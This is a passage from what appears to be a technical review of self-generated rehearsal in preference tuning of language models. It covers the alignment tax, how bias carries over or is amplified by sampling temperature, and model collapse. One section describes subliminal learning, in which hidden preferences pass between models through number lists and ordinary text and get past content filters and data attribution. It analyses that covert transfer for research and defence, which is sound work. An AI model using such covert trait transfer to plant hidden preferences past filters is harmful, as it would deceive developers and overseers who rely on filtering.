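$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

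$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

and the language model can train on the pairs directly.

### How InstructGPT replayed its pretraining data

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, fine-tuned it on answers written by contractors, and trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings. The PPO stage then made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation. To limit the damage, they added a third term to the objective and called the result PPO-ptx:

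$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, which serves as the reference model, and $z$ is a text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The third term is ordinary next-token training on those texts. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. For each small batch, they computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and added the two.

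The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP are sets of questions about passages of text, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. "With examples" means that the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
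| SQuADv2, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Replay recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained examples, and about 70 to 80 per cent of it in most other rows. On DROP without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost, most of which seem to have been lost earlier, during supervised tuning. But the supervised column is only a rough guide to where PPO began, because the PPO runs started from a separate model that had trained on the contractors' answers for less time and with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in.

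The contractors liked the answers about equally well with and without replay, but replay made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75 per cent of the time after PPO and 69 per cent after PPO-ptx. The smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 52 and 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-3 of the same size. Replaying web text seems to have reversed part of the effect of preference tuning.

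It also doubled the training time. With four pretraining examples per answer instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run. Using 32 looked better in preliminary tests but made training several times slower.

### Replay against model averaging

Lin and colleagues later found that a simpler method often beat replay. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and they trained the language model on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined.

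For the replay runs, they collected the best answers from such a run, went back to the starting checkpoint, and trained it on those answers mixed with pretraining text. They compared this with model averaging, which needs no old text. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before preference tuning and $\theta$ the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

$$(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Replay gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skill on reading comprehension, but averaging did better on common sense and translation.

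Lin and colleagues blame replay's results on poor coverage of the pretraining data. Their largest replay set had 1.6 billion tokens, four times as many as the alignment data. That is about 0.13 per cent of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens (they give lower figures, 0.01 per cent in one place and 0.03 in another). Some abilities may hardly appear in a sample that small. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by choosing replay texts that covered the weak subjects better.

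Like self-generated rehearsal, model averaging needs a checkpoint from before preference tuning but not the original data. Averaging takes almost no extra computation, so rehearsal would have to work better to be worth using.

### Replacing the pretraining text with the model's own

Suppose the developer replaces GPT-3's pretraining data in the PPO-ptx objective with text sampled from the reference model. The KL identity for self-generated text turns the third term into a second KL penalty, apart from a constant:

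$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{answers to preference prompts}}-\gamma\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}_{\text{the reference model's own text}}.$$

PPO and DPO already use the earlier checkpoint as the reference model, so the developer can use the less noisy KL loss for rehearsal without needing an extra model. Ouyang and colleagues needed many pretraining examples partly to get good gradient estimates, so rehearsal with the KL loss might need fewer examples.

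The new term can only preserve what the reference model could still do. Text from InstructGPT's supervised checkpoint would probably not have restored the zero-shot score on DROP, because that checkpoint had already lost most of the skill. Text from GPT-3 might have restored it, but would also have pulled the model back towards writing web pages, as real pretraining text does.

### Why the ordinary KL penalty is not enough

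Both penalties compare the tuned model with the reference model, but on different text. The ordinary penalty uses only the tuned model's answers to preference prompts. If those prompts all ask for everyday advice and tuning ruins the model's French, the ordinary penalty doesn't directly measure the damage. The rehearsal penalty measures it directly if the rehearsal set contains some French.

The penalties also compare the original and tuned models in opposite directions. The ordinary one averages over what the tuned model writes, so an answer that the model has stopped giving hardly counts. For example, when tuning cuts a continuation's probability from 10 to 0.1 per cent, the rehearsal penalty is 0.37 and the ordinary one is 0.10. As the probability approaches zero, the ordinary penalty rises only to 0.105, while the rehearsal penalty grows without limit.

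When a continuation's probability rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the numbers are reversed and the ordinary penalty is larger. That penalty is therefore better at stopping a model from adopting strange phrases that happen to score well with the reward model, so rehearsal supplements it rather than replacing it. Ouyang and colleagues got poor results with $\beta$ set to zero even when they replayed pretraining data.

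They also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of replay. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the replay weight $\gamma$ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not reverse them and greatly reduced the reward. Using GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is critical. Their experiment can't establish this, because the replay term differs from the KL penalty in several ways. It covers other subjects, penalises lost behaviour more heavily, and trains on real text instead of a model's predictions. Self-generated text should work nearly as well if the first two differences explain the replay term's success, but worse if the model needed information from real text. Ouyang and colleagues could have separated these explanations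 by rehearsing documents sampled from GPT-3, but they didn't try it.

DPO leaves a similar gap, because its loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on the answers in the preference pairs and doesn't directly measure changes on other subjects. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation of forgetting after fine-tuning, argues that preference data still implicitly preserves parts of the reference model, because it encodes relative judgements rather than exact answers to copy. A developer who wants more protection could add a rehearsal term and minimise $L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$.

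### What carries over from supervised tuning

A limited search found no published test of self-generated rehearsal during preference tuning. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, likewise describe work on self-synthesized rehearsal and self-distillation as mainly concerned with supervised tuning. (This is not the Kim team that studied how self-distillation affects reasoning.)

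*Thomson* (2026) describes the nearest case, a DPO stage meant to strengthen abilities that earlier training had weakened, such as mathematics and safety. The preferred answers come from other open-weight models, and a judge model ranks the answers. The trained model's own answer is used only as the rejected answer, and only if it ranks third or lower. This is almost the opposite of self-generated rehearsal, because it trains the model away from its own answers.

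*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses replay during DPO, with general preference pairs making up half of the training data. The average score on six general tests fell by 0.008 points during this stage, which is within the measurement error of 0.5. But there was no run without replay, so the pairs may have done little to prevent a larger drop.

The theory of self-generated rehearsal should also apply to preference tuning, because it doesn't depend on the loss for the new task. Unfiltered samples from the reference model still produce no gradient on average until preference tuning has changed the model, and a small set of samples will still miss rare skills. The choice of text probably matters in the same way. Shi and colleagues found that rehearsed documents preserved knowledge better than they preserved behaviour as an assistant, and there is no obvious reason to expect a different result with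 preference tuning.

Marek and colleagues found that self-generated text could replace pretraining data without loss of performance, but their models were learning from fixed texts. Their result therefore doesn't establish how much rehearsal would help during preference tuning with reinforcement learning, which may cause less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised tuning across several tasks and model families and found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, mainly because the model trains on answers it has just written itself. Performance can still drop, however. After InstructGPT's PPO stage, the largest model scored about 14 points lower on SQuADv2 than the supervised model and 18 to 21 points lower than GPT-3.

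A bigger difference is that preference tuning is supposed to change how the model answers ordinary requests, and self-generated dialogues consist largely of ordinary requests with the old answers. A model can keep its old answers about cooking while it learns Spanish translation, but not while it learns to give better cooking advice.

For example, suppose a prompt has one good answer, with a reward of 1, and one bad answer, with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the good one 20 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution above raises this to 65 per cent. If the developer also rehearses the reference model's answers to the same prompt, with $\gamma=0.5$, the optimum falls to 42 per cent. SDFT's partial success in preserving safe behaviour is weak evidence about this problem, because the old refusals in that case were worth keeping.

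One way to avoid the conflict would be to rehearse only subjects that preference tuning isn't meant to change, such as translation, code and mathematics. Another would be to score the rehearsed dialogues with the reward model and discard those that score low. Rehearsal filtered this way would no longer simply preserve the reference model's behavior, but that may be an advantage in preference tuning.

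### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

Kim and colleagues reduce the tax without any old text, by training on fewer and better-chosen preference pairs. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three measurements:

- **Reference margin:** the difference between the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives to the preferred answer and to the rejected one. A large positive margin means the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a large negative one means it would have to overturn a strong preference.
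- **Length difference:** the difference in tokens between the two answers. When it is large, length can dominate the DPO update.
- **Word overlap:** how closely the prompt and preferred answer resemble a collection of general test questions, with more weight on rarer words.

To check these measurements, they sorted the preference data by each measurement in turn, split it into five equal groups, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. Training on the group with the safest reference margins lowered the average score on five general tests by 0.08 points, while training on the riskiest group lowered it by 3.48. When the data was sorted by length difference, the drops were 0.38 points for the safest group and 2.19 for the riskiest. Word overlap had no clear relation to forgetting, but the model learned the preferences better from pairs with little overlap.

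BALIGN combines the scores and keeps the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest risk. The table shows the results for DPO on harmlessness data. "General" is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. "Preference" is the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Llama: general | Llama: preference | Qwen2.5-7B: general |
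|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3 | 81.5 |
| All | 71.4 | 53.9 | 80.0 |
| Random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 | 80.8 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 | 81.4 |

On Llama, most of the protection against forgetting comes from using less data. Training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs prevented 4.3 of the 5.4 points of forgetting, and selecting the pairs carefully prevented less than 0.2 points more. Selection did help the model learn the preferences, and the model scored higher than after training on all the pairs. On Qwen, selection also cut the remaining forgetting from 0.7 points to 0.1.

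The preference score only compares the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, so it doesn't measure whether the models write better answers. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same general tests, which may have inflated its scores on them. They include no replay baseline, so their results don't show whether selection protects general scores more than rehearsal does. But selection takes much less compute, at most one pass of the reference model over the pairs, so a developer could apply it first and add rehearsal only if the general scores still fell.

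## Whether earlier biases and errors carry over

Self-generated rehearsal keeps a model's biases as well as its skills because the rehearsal loss rewards agreement with the reference model, whether that model is right or wrong. Whether rehearsal can also strengthen a bias depends largely on how the developer samples the text.

### Keeping a bias and strengthening it

Suppose that in stories about an engineer, a model writes "he" 70 per cent of the time and "she" 30 per cent. The developer now trains it on new stories in which half the engineers are women. With enough training and no rehearsal, the model would move to 50 per cent. If the developer adds rehearsal stories about engineers, the loss has two targets, and it is lowest when the model writes "he" with probability

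$$q = \frac{0.5 + 0.7\,\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the rehearsal stories relative to the new ones. With equal weights, $q$ is 60 per cent. This is bias carry-over: the model is less biased than before, but more biased than the new training alone would have left it. Bias amplification would mean ending above 70 per cent.

Detecting carry-over requires comparing the model with another that learned the new data without rehearsal, while detecting amplification requires comparing it with the reference model.

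Rehearsal is meant to preserve what the model already does, so it also preserves earlier biases and errors, though how strongly is an open question. The same effect can keep the model from picking up a stronger bias from the new data. If 90 per cent of the engineers in the new stories were men, the same rehearsal would hold the model at 80 per cent. This protection is useful to a developer who trains a carefully tuned chat model on unvetted text.

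Errors behave much the same way. When the new data directly corrects an error, the model usually learns the correction despite rehearsal, because the data consistently supports one answer. Errors on subjects the new data doesn't cover mostly survive with or without rehearsal. Rehearsal probably matters most for errors that the new training would otherwise have corrected indirectly, such as a bad habit in estimating drug doses that medical training would have weakened.

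### Biases that real replay keeps too

Replaying the original corpus also carries biases forward, because the corpus contains them. If 70 per cent of the engineers in the corpus are men and the model has learned that proportion exactly, replaying the corpus and replaying unfiltered samples from the model both train towards the same proportion. Self-generation changes the result only where the model's text differs from the corpus.

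The departure can make either method the better choice. Suppose preference tuning had brought the model down from 70 to 55 per cent. Replaying the original web pages would pull it back towards 70, while replaying its own dialogues would keep it near 55. Something similar seems to have happened with InstructGPT, which became less truthful when OpenAI replayed GPT-3's pretraining data.

A model also generates made-up material that its corpus never contained, such as LAMOL's history of Libya, and rehearsal then trains the model on it. Self-distillation can remove the expressions of doubt that would have accompanied a wrong answer. Sampling settings can also distort the generated text, even when the model matches the corpus.

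### How sampling turns 70 per cent into 77

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.7, odds of 70 to 30 for "he" over "she", or 2.33, become $2.33^{1.43} = 3.36$, so "he" appears in 77 per cent of samples and "she" in 23 per cent. Top-p sampling at 0.9 then removes the less likely of two answers if the other has at least 90 per cent. At this temperature, that happens when the more likely answer's probability before the temperature adjustment exceeds about 82 per cent.

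| Share of "he" in the model's own predictions | In samples at temperature 0.7 | With top-p 0.9 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 57% |
| 70% | 77% | 77% |
| 80% | 88% | 88% |
| 85% | 92% | 100% |
| 95% | 99% | 100% |

Truncation therefore most affects answers that are already rare. If 15 per cent of the engineers in a model's stories are women, its truncated rehearsal stories would have no women engineers. If the new data doesn't mention engineers, nothing in it would counteract this, and enough next-token training on the rehearsal stories would move the model towards making all its engineers men, amplifying the original bias.

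The model's most common answer becomes more frequent in the samples, whether it is right or wrong. If the model gives a particular date 60 per cent of the time, for example, the samples contain that date 64 per cent of the time. A model that is usually right could therefore improve its average test score while its most common mistakes become harder to change.

Lower temperatures don't always favour the larger group, because sampling works on tokens rather than on groups. Suppose a story about an engineer opens with a name, and the model gives men's names a 70 per cent probability, spread evenly over 70 names, and women's names 30 per cent, all of it on "Maria". At a temperature of 0.7, without truncation, Maria's share rises to 65 per cent. The developer therefore has to count how often each group appears in the generated text to find out how the balance has changed.

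Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids the distortion. Using a KL loss removes most of it, because the target probabilities for the pronoun are still 70 and 30 per cent. However, skewed samples still affect which situations the model rehearses.

Matching a whole distribution may have its own risks. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compared ways of tuning embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, to match people with jobs. Tuning by distillation raised gender and stereotype bias on two benchmarks, while tuning the same base model to classify texts had no detectable effect. But these models don't generate text, so the result is only weak evidence that KL rehearsal carries a similar risk.

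Sun and colleagues, whose default SA-SFT settings are in the table, warn that mixing self-generated data into fine-tuning may amplify inherited biases, but they did not test for bias.

### Mixing deliberately biased text into real data

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) is the most detailed study of how biased generated text affects a model. Li, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the two other Li groups, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write training examples, mixed these with real ones, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Generated text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the data.

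To control the bias, the researchers wrote prompts that deliberately produced it. Some prompts placed the bias in background information, and others compared groups directly. Each approach had three versions: one named a single characteristic such as gender, one named several, and one only implied them through a person's name. This gave six kinds of bias. The researchers then tested the models on ten tasks involving gender or culture.

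The gender results were fairly consistent. When the training data included generated biographies, the model identified men's professions more accurately and women's less accurately. Recommended salaries rose for both but more for men, except with one kind of bias. The model also selected more Spanish candidates and fewer Arabic ones in a hiring task.

The cultural results were more varied. Models got worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia, even when the share of generated text was small. Shares of 10 or 20 per cent generally improved performance on tasks less directly related to bias, such as detecting hate speech. In generated stories, language about Spanish characters became less negative, while language about Arabic characters became more negative at shares of 20 and 50 per cent.

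A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, the model recommended higher salaries for women, lower salaries for men, and more women for jobs. They suggest that tuning for human values had made the model favour historically underrepresented groups. This can't be the whole explanation, since Meta also preference-tuned the Llama model.

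Their three remedies helped in different places:

- **Warning:** A sentence before each generated example said that the text might contain bias. This worked better for gender than for culture, and better for classification than for detailed writing.
- **Masking:** A placeholder replaced words such as "Arabic". This helped most when only 5 per cent of the data was generated and the bias was explicit.
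- **Alignment loss:** An extra loss penalised the squared difference between the average embeddings of real and generated examples. This worked best when the two kinds of text were far apart and the task was a coarse one, such as recommending a salary.

None of the three worked on every task. The alignment loss also requires real text to align with, so a developer who has none cannot use it.

Li and colleagues used data augmentation to generate more examples for the tasks at hand, whereas rehearsal protects old behaviour while the model learns something else. They also prompted for biased text, while rehearsal uses prompts that don't specify any particular content. Because their baseline was a model tuned only on real data, a wider gap shows what generated text added but not whether the bias exceeded its level before tuning. They kept the total number of examples the same, so more generated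 text meant less real text, which could have lowered performance by itself.

One of their conditions, a "neutral" prompt that asked for biographies without any gender cue, does resemble rehearsal. In the hiring task, the text from this prompt produced the largest disparities of all. This would have been hard to predict from a simple count of the biographies by gender, because Llama wrote more about women than about men for most professions, including professor and software engineer.

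### One round of a model's own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured bias before tuning, after tuning on human text, and after tuning on a model's own text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, on 27,752 human biographies split equally among 28 professions. They then had the trained model write new biographies and continued training on those.

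In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so people wrote roughly half of the text. In the other, it wrote a biography after seeing three real examples. The table shows the first round. "Gap" combines, across professions, the differences between how often the model recognises the profession from men's biographies and from women's. "Stereotype" is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 per cent would mean no preference.

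| Stage | Gap | Stereotype | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.3 | 55.6% | 44.4 |
| After human biographies | 13.2 | 57.8% | 42.1 |
| Then own text, from real openings | 15.8 | 61.3% | 42.0 |
| Then own text, from three examples | 16.4 | 59.7% | 40.6 |

Both measures of bias ended above their original level, so the bias was amplified. But the human biographies account for about half of the rise in the gap, so not all of it can be attributed to the generated text.

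The rest may not be due to generated text either, because these models also trained for longer. Proskurina and colleagues trained a control repeatedly on the human biographies, which is the comparison needed to separate the two causes, but they don't use it when they discuss their results. Sharpened sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which would raise a probability of 70 per cent to only 72 per cent.

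The experiment had no new task and no old data to protect, so it doesn't show what rehearsal would do. It does give a reason to measure bias separately from general ability. After one round of training on text the model had continued from real openings, its MMLU score was almost the same as after training on the human biographies, but both measures of bias had risen.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

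In the examples so far, a reader could find the bias by looking at the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also acquire a preference from text that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a chat model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
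2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.
5. Asked for its favourite animal, the student now says "cat" more often.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that the two models share. The pull that rehearsal exerts on the weights shows the idea. If the student's weights differ from the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$, training on the teacher's text changes them on average by $-\eta F\Delta$, with learning rate $\eta$ and Fisher information matrix $F$. To first order, the squared distance between the two models then changes by

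$$-2\eta\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \le 0.$$

The change can't be positive, whatever the text is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and other behaviour that depends on the same weights can change as a result. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will transfer.

It did suggest that teacher and student must start from the same weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this isn't necessary. They used two small base models, Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, and varied the starting weights of both, along with the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and the pretraining corpus for OLMo. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared the students with controls trained on lists from an unbiased model.

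The table shows how many runs ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise in the animal's probability, in percentage points, among those runs.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different pretraining | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
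| Different starting weights, same pretraining | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, but it was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same model. The medians understate this difference because they exclude unsuccessful runs, which were more common when the two came from different models. Some of the strongest transfer in Pythia came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

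In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote the text themselves and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. With this on-policy training, sharing a model no longer gave a consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 comparisons, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than one from the student's own model.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most early experiments on subliminal learning used LoRA, whose rank sets how many directions the weight update can use. Nief and colleagues varied the rank on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks, and weakened at high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings.

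Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern to the learning rate in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

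Other experiments also suggest that transfer isn't an artefact. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the probability of the teacher's trait rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and about 31-fold at rank 256 in students based on Qwen3-VL. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for transfer, although a low rank makes it much easier when data is limited. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical developer should expect.

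Feng and colleagues' explanation is that regularization, meaning any restriction on how freely a model can fit its data, favours simple changes such as acquiring a love of cats. Penalties on the size of the weight update also strengthened transfer. This matters for rehearsal because developers use such restrictions to reduce forgetting. However, the traits in these experiments were mostly simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether the same relationships hold for on-policy self-distillation.

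Nief and colleagues' finding about context is harder to dismiss. Their students usually showed the preference only when the prompt resembled the one used in training. One student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt from its training but only 13 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Rehearsal dialogues often use the same chat template as later users' conversations, which makes a match more likely.

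### The closest possible teacher

In self-generated rehearsal, the teacher is the reference model and the student begins as an identical copy. The same-model results suggest that text from such a closely matched teacher passes on its traits unusually well. But the student already has those traits at first, so rehearsing unfiltered samples at temperature 1 can't give it a preference it never had. Once the new task has changed the student, rehearsal can pull it back towards the reference model even in traits that the text doesn't mention.

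The dialogues used in SA-SFT protected mathematical ability even though they contained no mathematics. A bias could similarly survive after a developer removed every text that expressed it. The comparison is only suggestive, because ordinary conversation exercises reasoning but may have much less to do with a particular stereotype.

However, if the developer generates the dialogues with a special system prompt and leaves that prompt out of training, the teacher and student differ from the start, as they did in the cat experiments. For example, asking for dialogues in the voice of an enthusiastic salesman might transfer some of that character to the student, even through replies that seem neutral. Using the same system prompt for generation and training avoids this.

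### What a content filter can miss

A filter can remove insults, explicit stereotypes and wrong answers that a checker recognises. A developer can also rebalance the text. For example, discarding four in every seven stories about male engineers would turn a 70/30 split into 50/50, and rehearsal would then push against the old bias.

Filters examine one text at a time, so they can miss a preference, such as a love of elephants, that shows only in the statistics of the whole collection. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random at those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. More of the signal in OLMo therefore lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

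Ordinary text can carry preferences too. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. A program and a language model that had been told what to look for removed any answer that referred to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often identify traces of it in those answers, so a better filter might have caught more.

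Another approach is to estimate which training data caused a behaviour and remove it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this isn't reliable. In some cases, training on the tokens rated least influential produced as much subliminal learning as training on randomly selected tokens.

With KL loss, biases can get past a text filter even more directly, because the loss also covers words that never appear in the text. In a related on-policy experiment that used the ten most likely tokens at each position, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. This greatly reduced transfer but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model, perhaps because related words remained.

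A developer can also miss an inherited bias by testing for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher model that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Transfer also occurred through solutions to school mathematics problems and through Python code, both plausible rehearsal data. A developer who checks only whether the model still prefers male engineers might miss a change in how it describes mechanics or pilots.

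### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no experiment that measures a bias before new training and again afterward under three separate conditions: no rehearsal, real replay, and self-generated rehearsal. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) does part of this by measuring gender bias in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning on the model's own answers. However, it studies how mistakes in users' writing affect bias, and it does not include a comparison with real replay.

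The experiment would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo 3. The new task should weaken a known bias, so that rehearsal has something to carry over. The invented figures below show how to read the results for the engineer example.

| Model | Share of "he" |
|---|---|
| Before the new training | 70% |
| New task alone | 58% |
| With real replay | 65% |
| With own text, temperature 1 | 67% |
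| With own text, temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 | 73% |

In this case, rehearsal at temperature 1 would cause 9 points of carry-over (67 against 58). Real replay would have caused 7 of those points, so self-generation would add 2. At the lower temperature, the model would end 3 points above its starting level, which would be amplification.

All versions should use the same new data and number of training steps. They should also keep the old skills about equally well. Otherwise, the least effective rehearsal method could look fairest because it preserves less of everything, including the bias. Researchers would have to tune the weight of each kind of rehearsal to match the versions on old skills, using tests that don't involve the bias.

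Each repetition of the experiment needs a newly generated rehearsal set to show how much the results vary, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the text affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used in training. To measure errors as well, the researchers could list questions that the reference model gets wrong, include corrections for some of them in the new data, and count how many wrong answers return.

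In another version, the researchers would test the content filter by removing every text about occupations or gender from both kinds of rehearsal data and replacing it with other text from the same source. If the model stayed near 67 per cent with the filtered self-generated text but fell to 58 with the filtered real text, the bias would be passing through text that mentions neither occupations nor gender.

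## What happens when rehearsal is repeated over many updates

A developer who updates a model every month has to choose which version writes each month's rehearsal data. The newest version has the most recent skills, but its text helps train the next version, which writes the text for the one after that. A small distortion in each round can therefore add up.

### From 70 per cent to 92 in three rounds

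In the engineer example, a model that writes "he" 70 per cent of the time produces rehearsal stories with "he" in 77 per cent of them at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Suppose the next model learns that proportion exactly and writes the next set at the same temperature. "He" then appears in 85 per cent of the stories, and in 92 per cent one round later. Each round raises the odds to the power $1/\tau$, so after $n$ rounds they are

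$$o_n = o_0^{\,(1/\tau)^n},$$

where $o_0$ is 70/30. Three rounds at a temperature of 0.7 have the same effect as one round at 0.34. Adding top-p sampling at 0.9 removes "she" entirely in the third round, because "he" has by then passed 90 per cent.

This is a worst case because it assumes that the new data never mentions engineers, that the newest model writes every set, and that each model trains with next-token loss until it matches the sharpened samples. If training moved each model only halfway to the proportion in the samples, the model's proportion would be 81 per cent after three rounds.

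Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the steady push towards "he", but the model can still lose rare subjects by chance. A subject that appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts has a 74 per cent chance of being absent from a set of 300. A model that fully fitted such a set would never write about the subject again, so the subject would be missing from every later set too.

### Model collapse and its remedy

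In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of decline, which researchers call model collapse. According to Proskurina and colleagues, models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models drift progressively away from the original data and lose low-probability events.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that keeping real data alongside the generated data limits how large the error can grow. In the engineer example, if half the stories in each round are real and 70 per cent of those use "he", the model's share of "he" settles at 78 per cent. If only a tenth of the stories are real, it settles at 96 per cent.

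This works against a systematic tilt only if the share of real stories stays constant. Suppose the developer starts with one set of real stories, adds a generated set of equal size each round, and trains a fresh model on everything so far. The share of real stories then shrinks, and "he" still becomes more common, but more slowly, reaching 85 per cent after ten rounds instead of two.

Users of self-generated rehearsal lack the original data, so they can't apply this remedy directly. The guarantee that Racca and colleagues prove for countable classes of languages has a similar limit, since it holds only if every valid string eventually appears among the examples.

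The real data in the new task corrects the model only on the subjects it covers. Real Spanish translations, for example, can stop the model's Spanish from drifting while barely affecting its stories about engineers. If the new data mentions engineers, it pulls the model towards the proportions in that data, which may differ from those in the original corpus.

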